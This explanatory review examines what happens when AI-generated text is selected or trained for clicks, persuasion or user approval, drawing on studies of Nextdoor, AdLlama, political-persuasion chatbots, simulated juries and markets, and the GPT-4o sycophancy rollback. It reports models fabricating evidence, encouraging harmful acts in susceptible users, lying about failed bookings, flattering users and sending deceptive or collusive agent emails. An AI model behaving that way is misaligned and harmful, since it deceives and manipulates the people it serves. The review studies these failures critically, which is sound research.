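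*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that a change that raises a score may not improve results with users, even if the score agrees with human judgement on individual outputs. Before trusting an offline gain, a company has to check, across many past changes, whether those that raised the score more also did better online. Schultzberg tried this on 183 changes from the Upworthy archive and found only a weak relationship, even though both the offline and online effects were measured precisely. The resulting decision rule sent all 183 changes to an A/B test.

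### The neighbour's breakup

In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a post opened with "Good morning neighbors." ChatGPT's subject line for it was "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car". The reward model chose that line, and users clicked on it more.

The line is far more informative than the greeting, and if the neighbour needed a lift, it may also have helped her. In another example, a line about a condo catching fire beat "Friends of ours!" In cases like these, the more informative candidate gets more clicks, so the score correlates positively with informativeness even though it doesn't measure it.

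The neighbour began her post with a greeting, but the system put her breakup in the subject line. Nextdoor emailed each post about 600 times on average. People who would never have opened the email could read about the breakup in their inboxes. The reward function had no term for privacy or for whether she would have minded.

ChatGPT's instructions did limit what it could invent. They required it to copy a phrase exactly and not to use people's names. These rules were a constraint that every candidate had to meet, whatever its reward. They also improved engagement, shrinking the loss of sessions from 6.5% to 2.8%, so here the company didn't have to give up clicks to stay faithful to the post.

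The constraint limited ChatGPT to words from the post but let it choose which ones to use. From a post saying "The rumour that the school is closing is false", it could copy "the school is closing" without breaking the rule. ChatGPT was also asked for a line "that brings curiosity" and advised to cut long phrases before the end, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ...". That line uses only the user's words, but it leaves out the part that would tell readers whether the post matters to them.

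Zeng and colleagues describe the reward model as a second safeguard, meant to prevent spam-like or misleading subject lines. It can prevent such lines only to the extent that users click on them less, as they may when a line sounds like advertising. Zeng and colleagues report no count of misleading lines and no survey of the people whose posts the system used.

### Training the generator on clicks

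Nextdoor also tried training a generator on the winning subject lines. Most of the winners came from the old rule, so the generator largely learned to copy the start of the post. Its average reward was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, and the company kept ChatGPT.

Meta had more success with advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which to run, up to five in total, and Facebook's delivery system favours those that perform best.

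Jiang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 7 million pairs of past ads that differed only in their main text, labelling the ad with the higher click rate in each pair as better. They then trained AdLlama against this reward model with reinforcement learning. They applied the usual penalty for drifting from the original model and added a penalty for length, because AdLlama tended to write too much.

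The reward model picked the more clicked text in only about 57% of new pairs. Even so, in a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers, AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% compared with a model trained only to imitate good ads, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The true gain could be much smaller or larger, since the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked its suggestions.

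With too much training, AdLlama's reward kept rising but its text became irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues recognised this as overoptimisation and used a small set of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the model.

Clicks were also a proxy for what advertisers wanted, which was usually sales. Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases were too rare to give a reliable signal. They acknowledge not optimising for creativity, following an advertiser's instructions or variety across the platform, and they don't report whether AdLlama's ads made more false or exaggerated claims. Advertisers had to approve each version and knew their products well enough to spot an error, but an advertiser who profits from an exaggeration has less reason to reject it.

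### Better click prediction, few checks on accuracy

Models now predict clicks on headlines much better than Nextdoor's did. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Upworthy's tests up to September 2014 and evaluated it on later ones. It picked the winner in 86.5% of 2,892 pairs. Without that training, the same model scored 53.7%, and the much larger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1%. The headlines in each pair had clearly different click rates, which makes these pairs easier than most. Even so, people find it hard to say which headline in such a pair is catchier, according to Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng (2024), in *LOLA*.

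An editor could use a model this accurate to score hundreds of drafts before any reader saw one, whereas Upworthy could test only a few. Jung and An point out that nobody has yet tested such a model as a reward model for writing headlines. If it works, it will select more strongly for clicks, and therefore for any good or bad qualities that go with them.

In one pair, the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click rate of 1.20%. The other headline, which named the superhero as Batman and the illness as PTSD, got 0.27%. The trained model correctly picked the vaguer headline as the winner, while Opus 5.5 picked the more informative one.

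Few studies have measured accuracy or trust alongside clicks. Jung and An cite 2026 work by Ellen Peters and colleagues, who found that numerals in headlines raised clicks by 5.2% and also made headlines seem more informative and easier to remember, although a headline can seem informative and still be wrong. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) tries to make headlines more attractive while preserving their original meaning, but it trains its guide models on news headlines and artificial clickbait, not on records of what readers clicked. El and Zou (2025) checked sales pitches for misrepresentation, but their customers were simulated.

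## Replies chosen to change political opinions, and their accuracy

Chai and Nextdoor measured how selection changed users' activity, but not whether the selected texts were less accurate. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports experiments that did measure accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities, had chatbots argue for political positions, chose some of the replies by best-of-n and fact-checked the results.

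The score was the predicted change in a person's opinion. This differs from engagement, since someone can argue with a chatbot for an hour without changing their mind, or change it after two messages. But the procedure was the same as Chai's, and this score also left out accuracy. Unlike El and Zou's simulated elections, the experiments used real people, and randomly assigned who got the selected replies.

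### The experiments

The participants were UK adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot and rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. A control group mostly talked to a chatbot about something non-political, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

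The three studies ran from December 2024 to May 2025. They had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, because some took part more than once.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations from study 1. It predicted, from the conversation so far, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At each turn, the system chose a reply from 12 candidates in study 2 and from 20 in study 3. As with retention, the model had only one outcome per conversation to learn from, but this outcome arrived within minutes.

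Study 2 also tested imitation training, in which the researchers trained the generator on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from study 1. Participants who talked to the open models were randomly assigned to a version with selection, imitation training, both or neither.

### Selection raised persuasion and lowered accuracy

The open models were two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The commercial models were versions of GPT and Grok. The table shows the average change each method caused, with 95% intervals in brackets.

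| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models, study 2 | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) | +1.15 | −2.22 (−3.13 to −1.31) |
| Imitation training, open models, study 2 | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) | +0.42 | +4.89 (3.99 to 5.80) |
| Selection, commercial models, study 2 | −0.08 (−1.05 to 0.88) | +0.11 | −1.20 (−3.19 to 0.79) |
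| Selection, commercial models, study 3 | +0.80 (0.33 to 1.26) | +0.32 | −0.30 (−1.08 to 0.47) |

Without either method, the open models moved opinions by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive. The smaller model gained the most, rising from 5.9 points to 9.0, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

Selection lowered accuracy by 2.22 percentage points and also increased the number of claims, so the number of false claims rose for both reasons. Suppose a conversation without selection has five claims, 75% of them accurate, which leaves 1.25 inaccurate claims on average. With selection, it would have 6.15 claims, 72.8% of them accurate, which leaves about 1.67 inaccurate. The user would read about a third more false claims, though also more true ones.

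Imitation training made the models' claims more accurate without making the models measurably more persuasive. Accuracy likely rose in part because most of the conversations available for imitation came from GPT-4o. In study 1, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the larger Llama model. Imitating a less accurate model might have lowered accuracy instead.

Llama models with both methods moved opinions by 9.1 and 9.9 points, about as much as with selection alone. If the two effects on accuracy add up, their claims were also about 2.7 points more accurate than those of models with neither. A designer could therefore gain both persuasion and accuracy by starting with a better generator, though selection would still lose some of the accuracy that generator provides.

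### Smaller effects in commercial models

Selection increased persuasion much less for the commercial models in study 3 than for the open models in study 2, even though study 3 chose from 20 candidates rather than 12. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 12 averages 1.63, so the gain should have been larger in study 3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidates varied too little. If all 20 replies make nearly the same argument, the best is only slightly more persuasive than the average.

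The commercial models showed no clear loss of accuracy from selection either. In study 3, the interval rules out a loss of more than about 1.1 points. But selection barely made these models more persuasive, so the result is only weak evidence of how accuracy would change if selection made them much more persuasive.

The paper's abstract claims more broadly that where its methods increased persuasion, they "also systematically decreased factual accuracy". The largest drops in accuracy came from changes other than selection. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version and 12.5 points less accurate. OpenAI has not explained all the differences between the two, so this comparison can't show that making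 a model more persuasive makes it less accurate.

Larger models, by contrast, were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among open models with the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in the computation used to build the model was associated with about 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 points more accuracy.

### Were false claims the reason people changed their minds?

Selection could have lowered accuracy in two ways. False claims might persuade people better, so that the reward model learned to favour them. Or the reward model might favour replies with many claims, which happen to contain more errors. In the second case, a company could remove the false claims without making the replies much less persuasive.

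Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight persuasion strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to moral values or presenting evidence. Strategies that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight strategies its 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The strategies also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a claim.

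Extra claims alone probably don't explain why selection worked. At 0.30 points each, the 1.15 claims that selection added would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. The selected replies may also have contained more relevant or better explained claims. Participants who read them rated their learning 3.3 points higher on a 100-point scale, although people who have just been persuaded may be more inclined to say they learned something.

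To test the effect of false claims directly, the researchers told one version of the larger Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with a version that had only the usual instructions to present evidence. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, while persuasion changed by −0.73 points (interval −1.74 to 0.28). The rise in inaccuracy was about as large as the one caused by selection, but it brought no measurable gain in persuasion. However, the instruction changed accuracy so little that the test can't show what would happen if most of the claims were invented.

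The researchers also compared all the conditions in each study, predicting persuasion from the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In study 3, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01, compared with 0.49 and 0.14 in study 2. Inaccurate claims did not persuade significantly better than accurate ones in any study. These are correlations across different models and instructions, and a better model may be both more accurate and more persuasive for other reasons.

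The evidence therefore suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product. A model that keeps adding facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and start making mistakes. A reward model that scores replies higher for containing more facts, and does not penalise errors, would then choose less accurate replies even if the errors persuaded nobody, because its scores would be negatively correlated with accuracy.

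The answer may differ when the position itself is false. Most of the 707 positions were about whether the UK should adopt a policy, and a chatbot can usually find true evidence for either side. It has less true evidence for a conspiracy theory. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes two competing possibilities: true claims may persuade better because they have more and better evidence, or a model may persuade better when it is free to invent the most compelling argument.

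*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) studied persuaders assigned to argue for true or false positions. Those arguing for false positions made more false and misleading statements. In one analysis of persuasive tactics, only flattery predicted success. But a chatbot may flatter people because they have started to agree with it, so the analysis cannot show which tactics work.

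### How reliable the accuracy scores are

GPT-4o picked out 466,769 claims, too many for people to check by hand, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

Two professional fact-checkers scored 198 messages for accuracy as a test of this method. The average of their scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the search model's scores, higher than the 0.67 correlation between the two fact-checkers. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the test doesn't show whether the method works as well on Llama's selected replies. If the search model gives low scores to true but obscure claims, and selection favours obscure claims, the real loss of accuracy would be smaller than 2.22 points.

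The accuracy figures also leave out conversations with no checkable claims, which were about a quarter of those with the open models. Selection increased the number of claims, so it may have changed which conversations were included. The accuracy comparison is therefore less reliable than the persuasion comparison, which included nearly everyone.

Finally, the method rates claims one at a time, so it can miss a reply that makes only true claims but misleads by leaving out the evidence for the other side. All the persuasive chatbots had instructions to argue for one side.

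### A more accurate chatbot in 2026

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and 1,500 UK adults. They gave the model the same instructions to present evidence, and used the same fact-checking method and 60 of the same issues. The chatbot's claims were 95.7% accurate, and support for the policies still rose by 12.6 points, so a chatbot can persuade people with evidence while making few false claims.

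The newer chatbot made about 2.9 times as many claims per message as the chatbots in the earlier studies, but the earlier average covers all eight strategies, including those that used few facts. With the same instructions to present evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about 28 claims per conversation, compared with about 8.5 for the newer chatbot. So some of the improvement in accuracy may come from shorter conversations with fewer claims. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made about 11 claims per conversation and only 84% of them were accurate.

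Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not use best-of-n, so their results don't show whether selecting for persuasion would make such an accurate model less accurate. Their 12.6-point change also can't be compared directly with the earlier effects, because they measured opinions before and after the conversation without a group that had no persuasive conversation, and they chose issues on which people had been relatively easy to persuade.

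### How large the effects are outside a survey

An extra 2.32 points is a small change for any one person. This gain from selection is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of ratings after the conversation in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's sample, which was about 27 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and other methods moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. About 30% of the claims in conversations using those combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Selection contributed only part of each difference.

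Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a separate experiment in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

In study 1, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. The researchers did not repeat this follow-up in the studies that used selection, so the extra 2.32 points may have faded at a different rate.

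Participants had to complete at least two turns of conversation to be paid. Most went well beyond that, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. But people outside a survey may not want to discuss policy with a chatbot at all, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider perhaps the most important limit on the effect in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that research on AI persuasion has mostly studied public policy and people in the US and UK.

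The effect also depends on what people know about the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that a label saying the chatbot was an AI made no real difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew. When they also told people that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, and showed them the instructions, the shift fell from about 13 points to 6.3. They did not test whether telling people how a system ranks its replies would have a similar effect.

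## Training models on the candidates that audiences prefer

A company can also collect the winning replies it chooses and use them as training data for rejection fine-tuning, as Nie and colleagues did with Meta's chatbots. The fine-tuned model then generates the next candidates, the company picks winners among those, and the cycle can repeat.

The effect of training a model on winning outputs depends a lot on which model wrote them. Hackenburg and colleagues' imitation training made Llama models more accurate, probably because most of the winning conversations came from a more accurate model. A model trained on its own winning outputs has no better model to imitate.

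### How rounds of selection add up

Suppose the company uses the same score in every round and the model learns to write exactly like the winners. On the rank scale used earlier, a reply from the original model ranks below u with probability u, and the better of two does so with probability u². If the company retrains the model on those winners and again keeps the better of two replies, the probability becomes (u²)², or u⁴, the same as for the best of four original replies. After k rounds of keeping the best of n replies and retraining, a single reply from the model has the same rank distribution as the best of nᵏ original replies.

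| Rounds of best-of-two | Equivalent n | KL divergence at most (nats) | Change in accuracy if ρ = −0.3 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.19 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.50 | −0.62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.93 | −0.97 |

The last column assumes, as before, that score and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation ρ.

Ten rounds of training need only twenty replies per training prompt, plus the computation for training, whereas ordinary best-of-1,024 needs 1,024 replies for every message. Cost and waiting time limited Chai's reranker to four candidates, but they restrict training on winning replies much less.

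Real training copies winners less exactly than this. The model may pick up features that the winners share by chance, or its outputs may become less varied, which leaves later rounds less to choose from. Readers may also tire of a style, as Upworthy's readers seem to have done, which changes how that style scores.

### Sales pitches, speeches and posts for simulated readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a single round of this kind. The title is their name for competitive success gained by sacrificing honesty or safety. They used two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to make the texts persuasive or popular while staying faithful to the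 source.

The experiment had five steps for each task:

1. The model wrote two texts for each of 1,024 items, with some reasoning before each text.
2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers, who each picked one of the two. The readers' characters came from a dialogue dataset, and one of them was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. The text that most readers picked went into the training set, along with the reasoning that preceded it.
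4. The model trained once on that set.
5. The original and trained models wrote texts for 1,024 new items. The simulated readers chose between them, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content.

El and Zou tried a variant called *text feedback*, which also trained the model to predict what each reader had thought of the two texts. Models trained this way were usually slightly better at winning over readers.

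The measure of success was the excess win rate, which is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above 50%. With text feedback, Qwen gained 0.5 points in sales, 3.0 in elections and 7.5 in social media, while Llama gained 5.9, 4.9 and 2.4 respectively. These gains are modest. If all readers ranked texts in the same way, a model that wrote exactly like the winners would beat the original two times in three, an excess of 16.7 points.

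The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged each behaviour before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
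| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but the percentages make some very small changes look large. Qwen's 39.6% rise amounts to about four more flagged sales pitches out of 1,024. The 188.6% rise is more substantial, from about 17 flagged posts to 49. In the same task, Llama's flagged posts fell from about 80 to 57, even though readers preferred its new posts.

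The paper's abstract also pairs some gains and harms that came from different models or training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain came from Llama with plain rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from training with text feedback. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a version of Qwen that gained 2.4 points. The social media figures come from the same model and training method.

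### Did the readers' choices cause the harm?

Choosing the better of two texts can at most double the share of texts with any given feature. If 1.66% of Qwen's original posts had an unsupported number, no more than 3.32% of the winning posts should have had one. But the trained model's rate was 4.79% with text feedback and 3.97% with plain rejection fine-tuning. Either training did more than teach the model to copy the winning posts, or the true starting rate was higher than 1.66%.

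The starting rate is uncertain. El and Zou repeated the whole study with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area. The untrained models had learned from neither audience, yet Qwen's starting rate for posts was 1.66% in the first study and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%. These gaps are about as large as most of the changes that El and Zou attribute to training. The margins they report don't capture this uncertainty, because they come from running GPT-4o's checks three times on the same texts.

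El and Zou did not include a comparison with models trained on losing or randomly chosen texts, which would have separated the effect of readers' preferences from that of the training itself. In their sales results, plain rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's win rate by only 0.08 points, while its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The rise in misrepresentation is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, training on readers' preferences does not obviously explain it. El and Zou do report strong correlations between gains and harms in eight of ten cases, but each correlation has at most three data points, one for the original model and one for each of its two trained versions.

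With the second audience, populist language still rose by 19% on average and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Qwen's flagged posts rose by 77% with text feedback but fell by 12% with plain rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the others depend more on the audience.

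### What the judges and human readers could tell

El and Zou's test for disinformation was narrow. GPT-4o flagged any number that did not appear in the source, so it would flag a true figure from the model's general knowledge but miss an invented quotation that contained no number. In one flagged post, the trained model put the death toll of a bombing at 80, while the article reported at least 78. The other tests covered different failings, such as a sales pitch for a watch case that mentioned a silicone material absent from the product description. Speeches counted as populist if they used charged language such as "take back", which can be divisive without being false.

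The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels against their own on 100 texts, and 88 matched. However, the sample had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, whereas most of the behaviours are rare. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one clean post in a hundred, those errors would account for more than half of Qwen's original 1.66%, and a sample of ten clean posts would probably not reveal the problem.

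In the one test with human participants, 38 people compared sales pitches by the original Llama model and the text-feedback version for 49 products, and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the text-feedback version's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated readers. El and Zou give a p-value of 0.00016, which treats the 925 choices as independent. But each person judged many products, and each product had about 19 judges. If everyone had agreed about every product, the test would have only 49 independent comparisons, and a 56% share could easily arise by chance.

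The test therefore gives some evidence that people share the simulated readers' taste in sales pitches. It did not measure whether people preferred the misleading ones, and El and Zou did not test speeches or posts on people. They acknowledge that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise invented claims. Simulated readers may also favour texts in a style like their own.

### Stronger training and a simulated jury

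*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with much stronger training. The models played prosecutors in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey and tried to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. The reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify than in an open debate.

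Reinforcement learning made the models much more persuasive. Before training, a 4-billion-parameter model raised a sceptical juror's probability of conviction from 10% by an average of 49 percentage points. After training, the average increase was 86 points, out of a possible 90. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Models trained against a neutral juror fabricated less often. The fabrication also carried over to simulated house sales and nutrition advice.

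Wei and colleagues found that misrepresentation, false information and pressing the juror to change its belief were among the tactics associated with the largest changes in belief, but logical argument also worked. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could favour whichever was easiest to find. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones, and a model juror may be easier to fool than a person.

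Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at the task, but it barely changed how often they used dishonest or coercive tactics. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, but much of the benefit wore off as training continued. Penalising each bad tactic more than halved their number over 200 steps, but persuasion then improved by only about 27%, compared with 76% or more without the penalty. The same model assigned the penalties and counted the bad tactics, so part of the drop may reflect tactics that it failed to notice.

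Competition can also encourage dishonesty when models aren't trained on the winning outputs. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, classified 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses in a simulation. They judged 12.6% to be false, manipulative, collusive or threatening, although the instructions did not suggest such behaviour. Models that made more profit did not send more of these emails. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), seller agents were instructed only to get their tools selected more often, and they distorted the listings. The number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence differed about tenfold between models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that agents adapted towards shorter but less accurate work without a specified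 reward function or any feedback. These results make El and Zou's general concern more plausible, but they also mean researchers can't attribute every false claim by a competing model to training on audience approval.

### Training on the approval of susceptible users

El and Zou's models wrote for an audience as a whole, whereas a chatbot writes for one person and often has information about that person that it can use to adapt its reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied this kind of adaptation over repeated rounds of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

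In each round, simulated users rated conversations with the latest version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers then trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels rather than pairs of replies to the same prompt. An early trial with a different training method gave similar results. The researchers built four settings in which users would sometimes reward bad behaviour.

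| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | A reply that didn't mention a failed booking | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky choice | Advice that led to a good experience in the short term | Leave out the dangers |
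| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The original model had safety training and rarely did most of these things, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. It could use background information about the users' characters to tell the groups apart, even when that information did not describe anyone as gullible. The majority's feedback did not prevent the harm, because the model could earn a thumbs-up from each group by replying to them differently.

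This kind of harm is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations would include two of them on average, and 13% of the time it would include none. An A/B test could even show a higher average rating for the trained model. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to show the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

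The researchers tried two main remedies:

- *Adding safety data.* They mixed established safety datasets into every round. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, however, so it looked safer than it was.
- *Filtering the conversations.* GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

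In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the plainly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before replying. When the model encouraged a harmful act, it nearly always justified doing so by appealing to the user's wellbeing, so someone reading the reasoning might have mistaken the advice for kindness.

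The researchers designed the simulated users to give bad feedback, and they call the risky-advice setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't measure how many real users would reward such replies. But they show that the number may not need to be large if the model can recognise those users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months later, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, that flattered users so much that many found it absurd. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with the user *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

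OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether the answers follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

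Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's own rules required the model to avoid it. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few people's impressions and chose to release the update.

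The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

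### Choosing a version by user approval

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews by The New York Times with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many versions of the April update and first narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested those versions on users. According to four employees, one version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back each day.

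This was best-of-n with whole models as the candidates. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the choice of which version to release. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily. Employees told the reporters that the performance figures outweighed these objections.

The replacement had a similar fault. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. If a company chooses only among recent versions, they may all share a problem, just as four replies from one chatbot can all contain the same error.

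Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes have a related weakness. Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies can inflate their scores by testing many private versions and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company enters sixteen equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 18 points too high on average. Random error was probably a smaller problem for HH. Users may really have preferred it, and the comparison didn't measure what was wrong with it.

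### How far one measure was to blame

OpenAI still used other rewards alongside user approval when it trained GPT-4o, so this was not a case of training on a single score. But when a company adds up several rewards, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Suppose a frank reply gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval, and a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 10%, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.63. If approval has a weight of 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.69 to 0.65. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the actual weights.

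The explanations also differ on how much the ratings contributed. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said that each of the changes may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff identified the cause as giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Nobody outside the company can check this, because OpenAI has not described a test of the same update without the new reward.

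The final decision was closer to a failure caused by relying on a single measure. HH had passed tests of intelligence and safety, but it stood out from the other versions because users liked it and came back. The testers' doubts were the only evidence against it, and OpenAI had no numerical measure of them to weigh against the favourable results.

People disagree about whether companies should train on such ratings at all. OpenAI considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail. A possible compromise is to use thumbs-down ratings to find faults without rewarding a model for praise. But the model could still learn to flatter users if they give a thumbs-down to replies that disagree with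 them.

How much harm the ratings did is less clear. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. But HH was the default for only a few days, and some of these conversations began before then. The cases do show that an average approval rating can miss serious harm to a small group. Altman later said there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", and so few people would hardly affect the result of an A/B test in which most users were pleased.

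### What changed afterwards

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block the release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term user satisfaction. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy three years earlier, in 2022.

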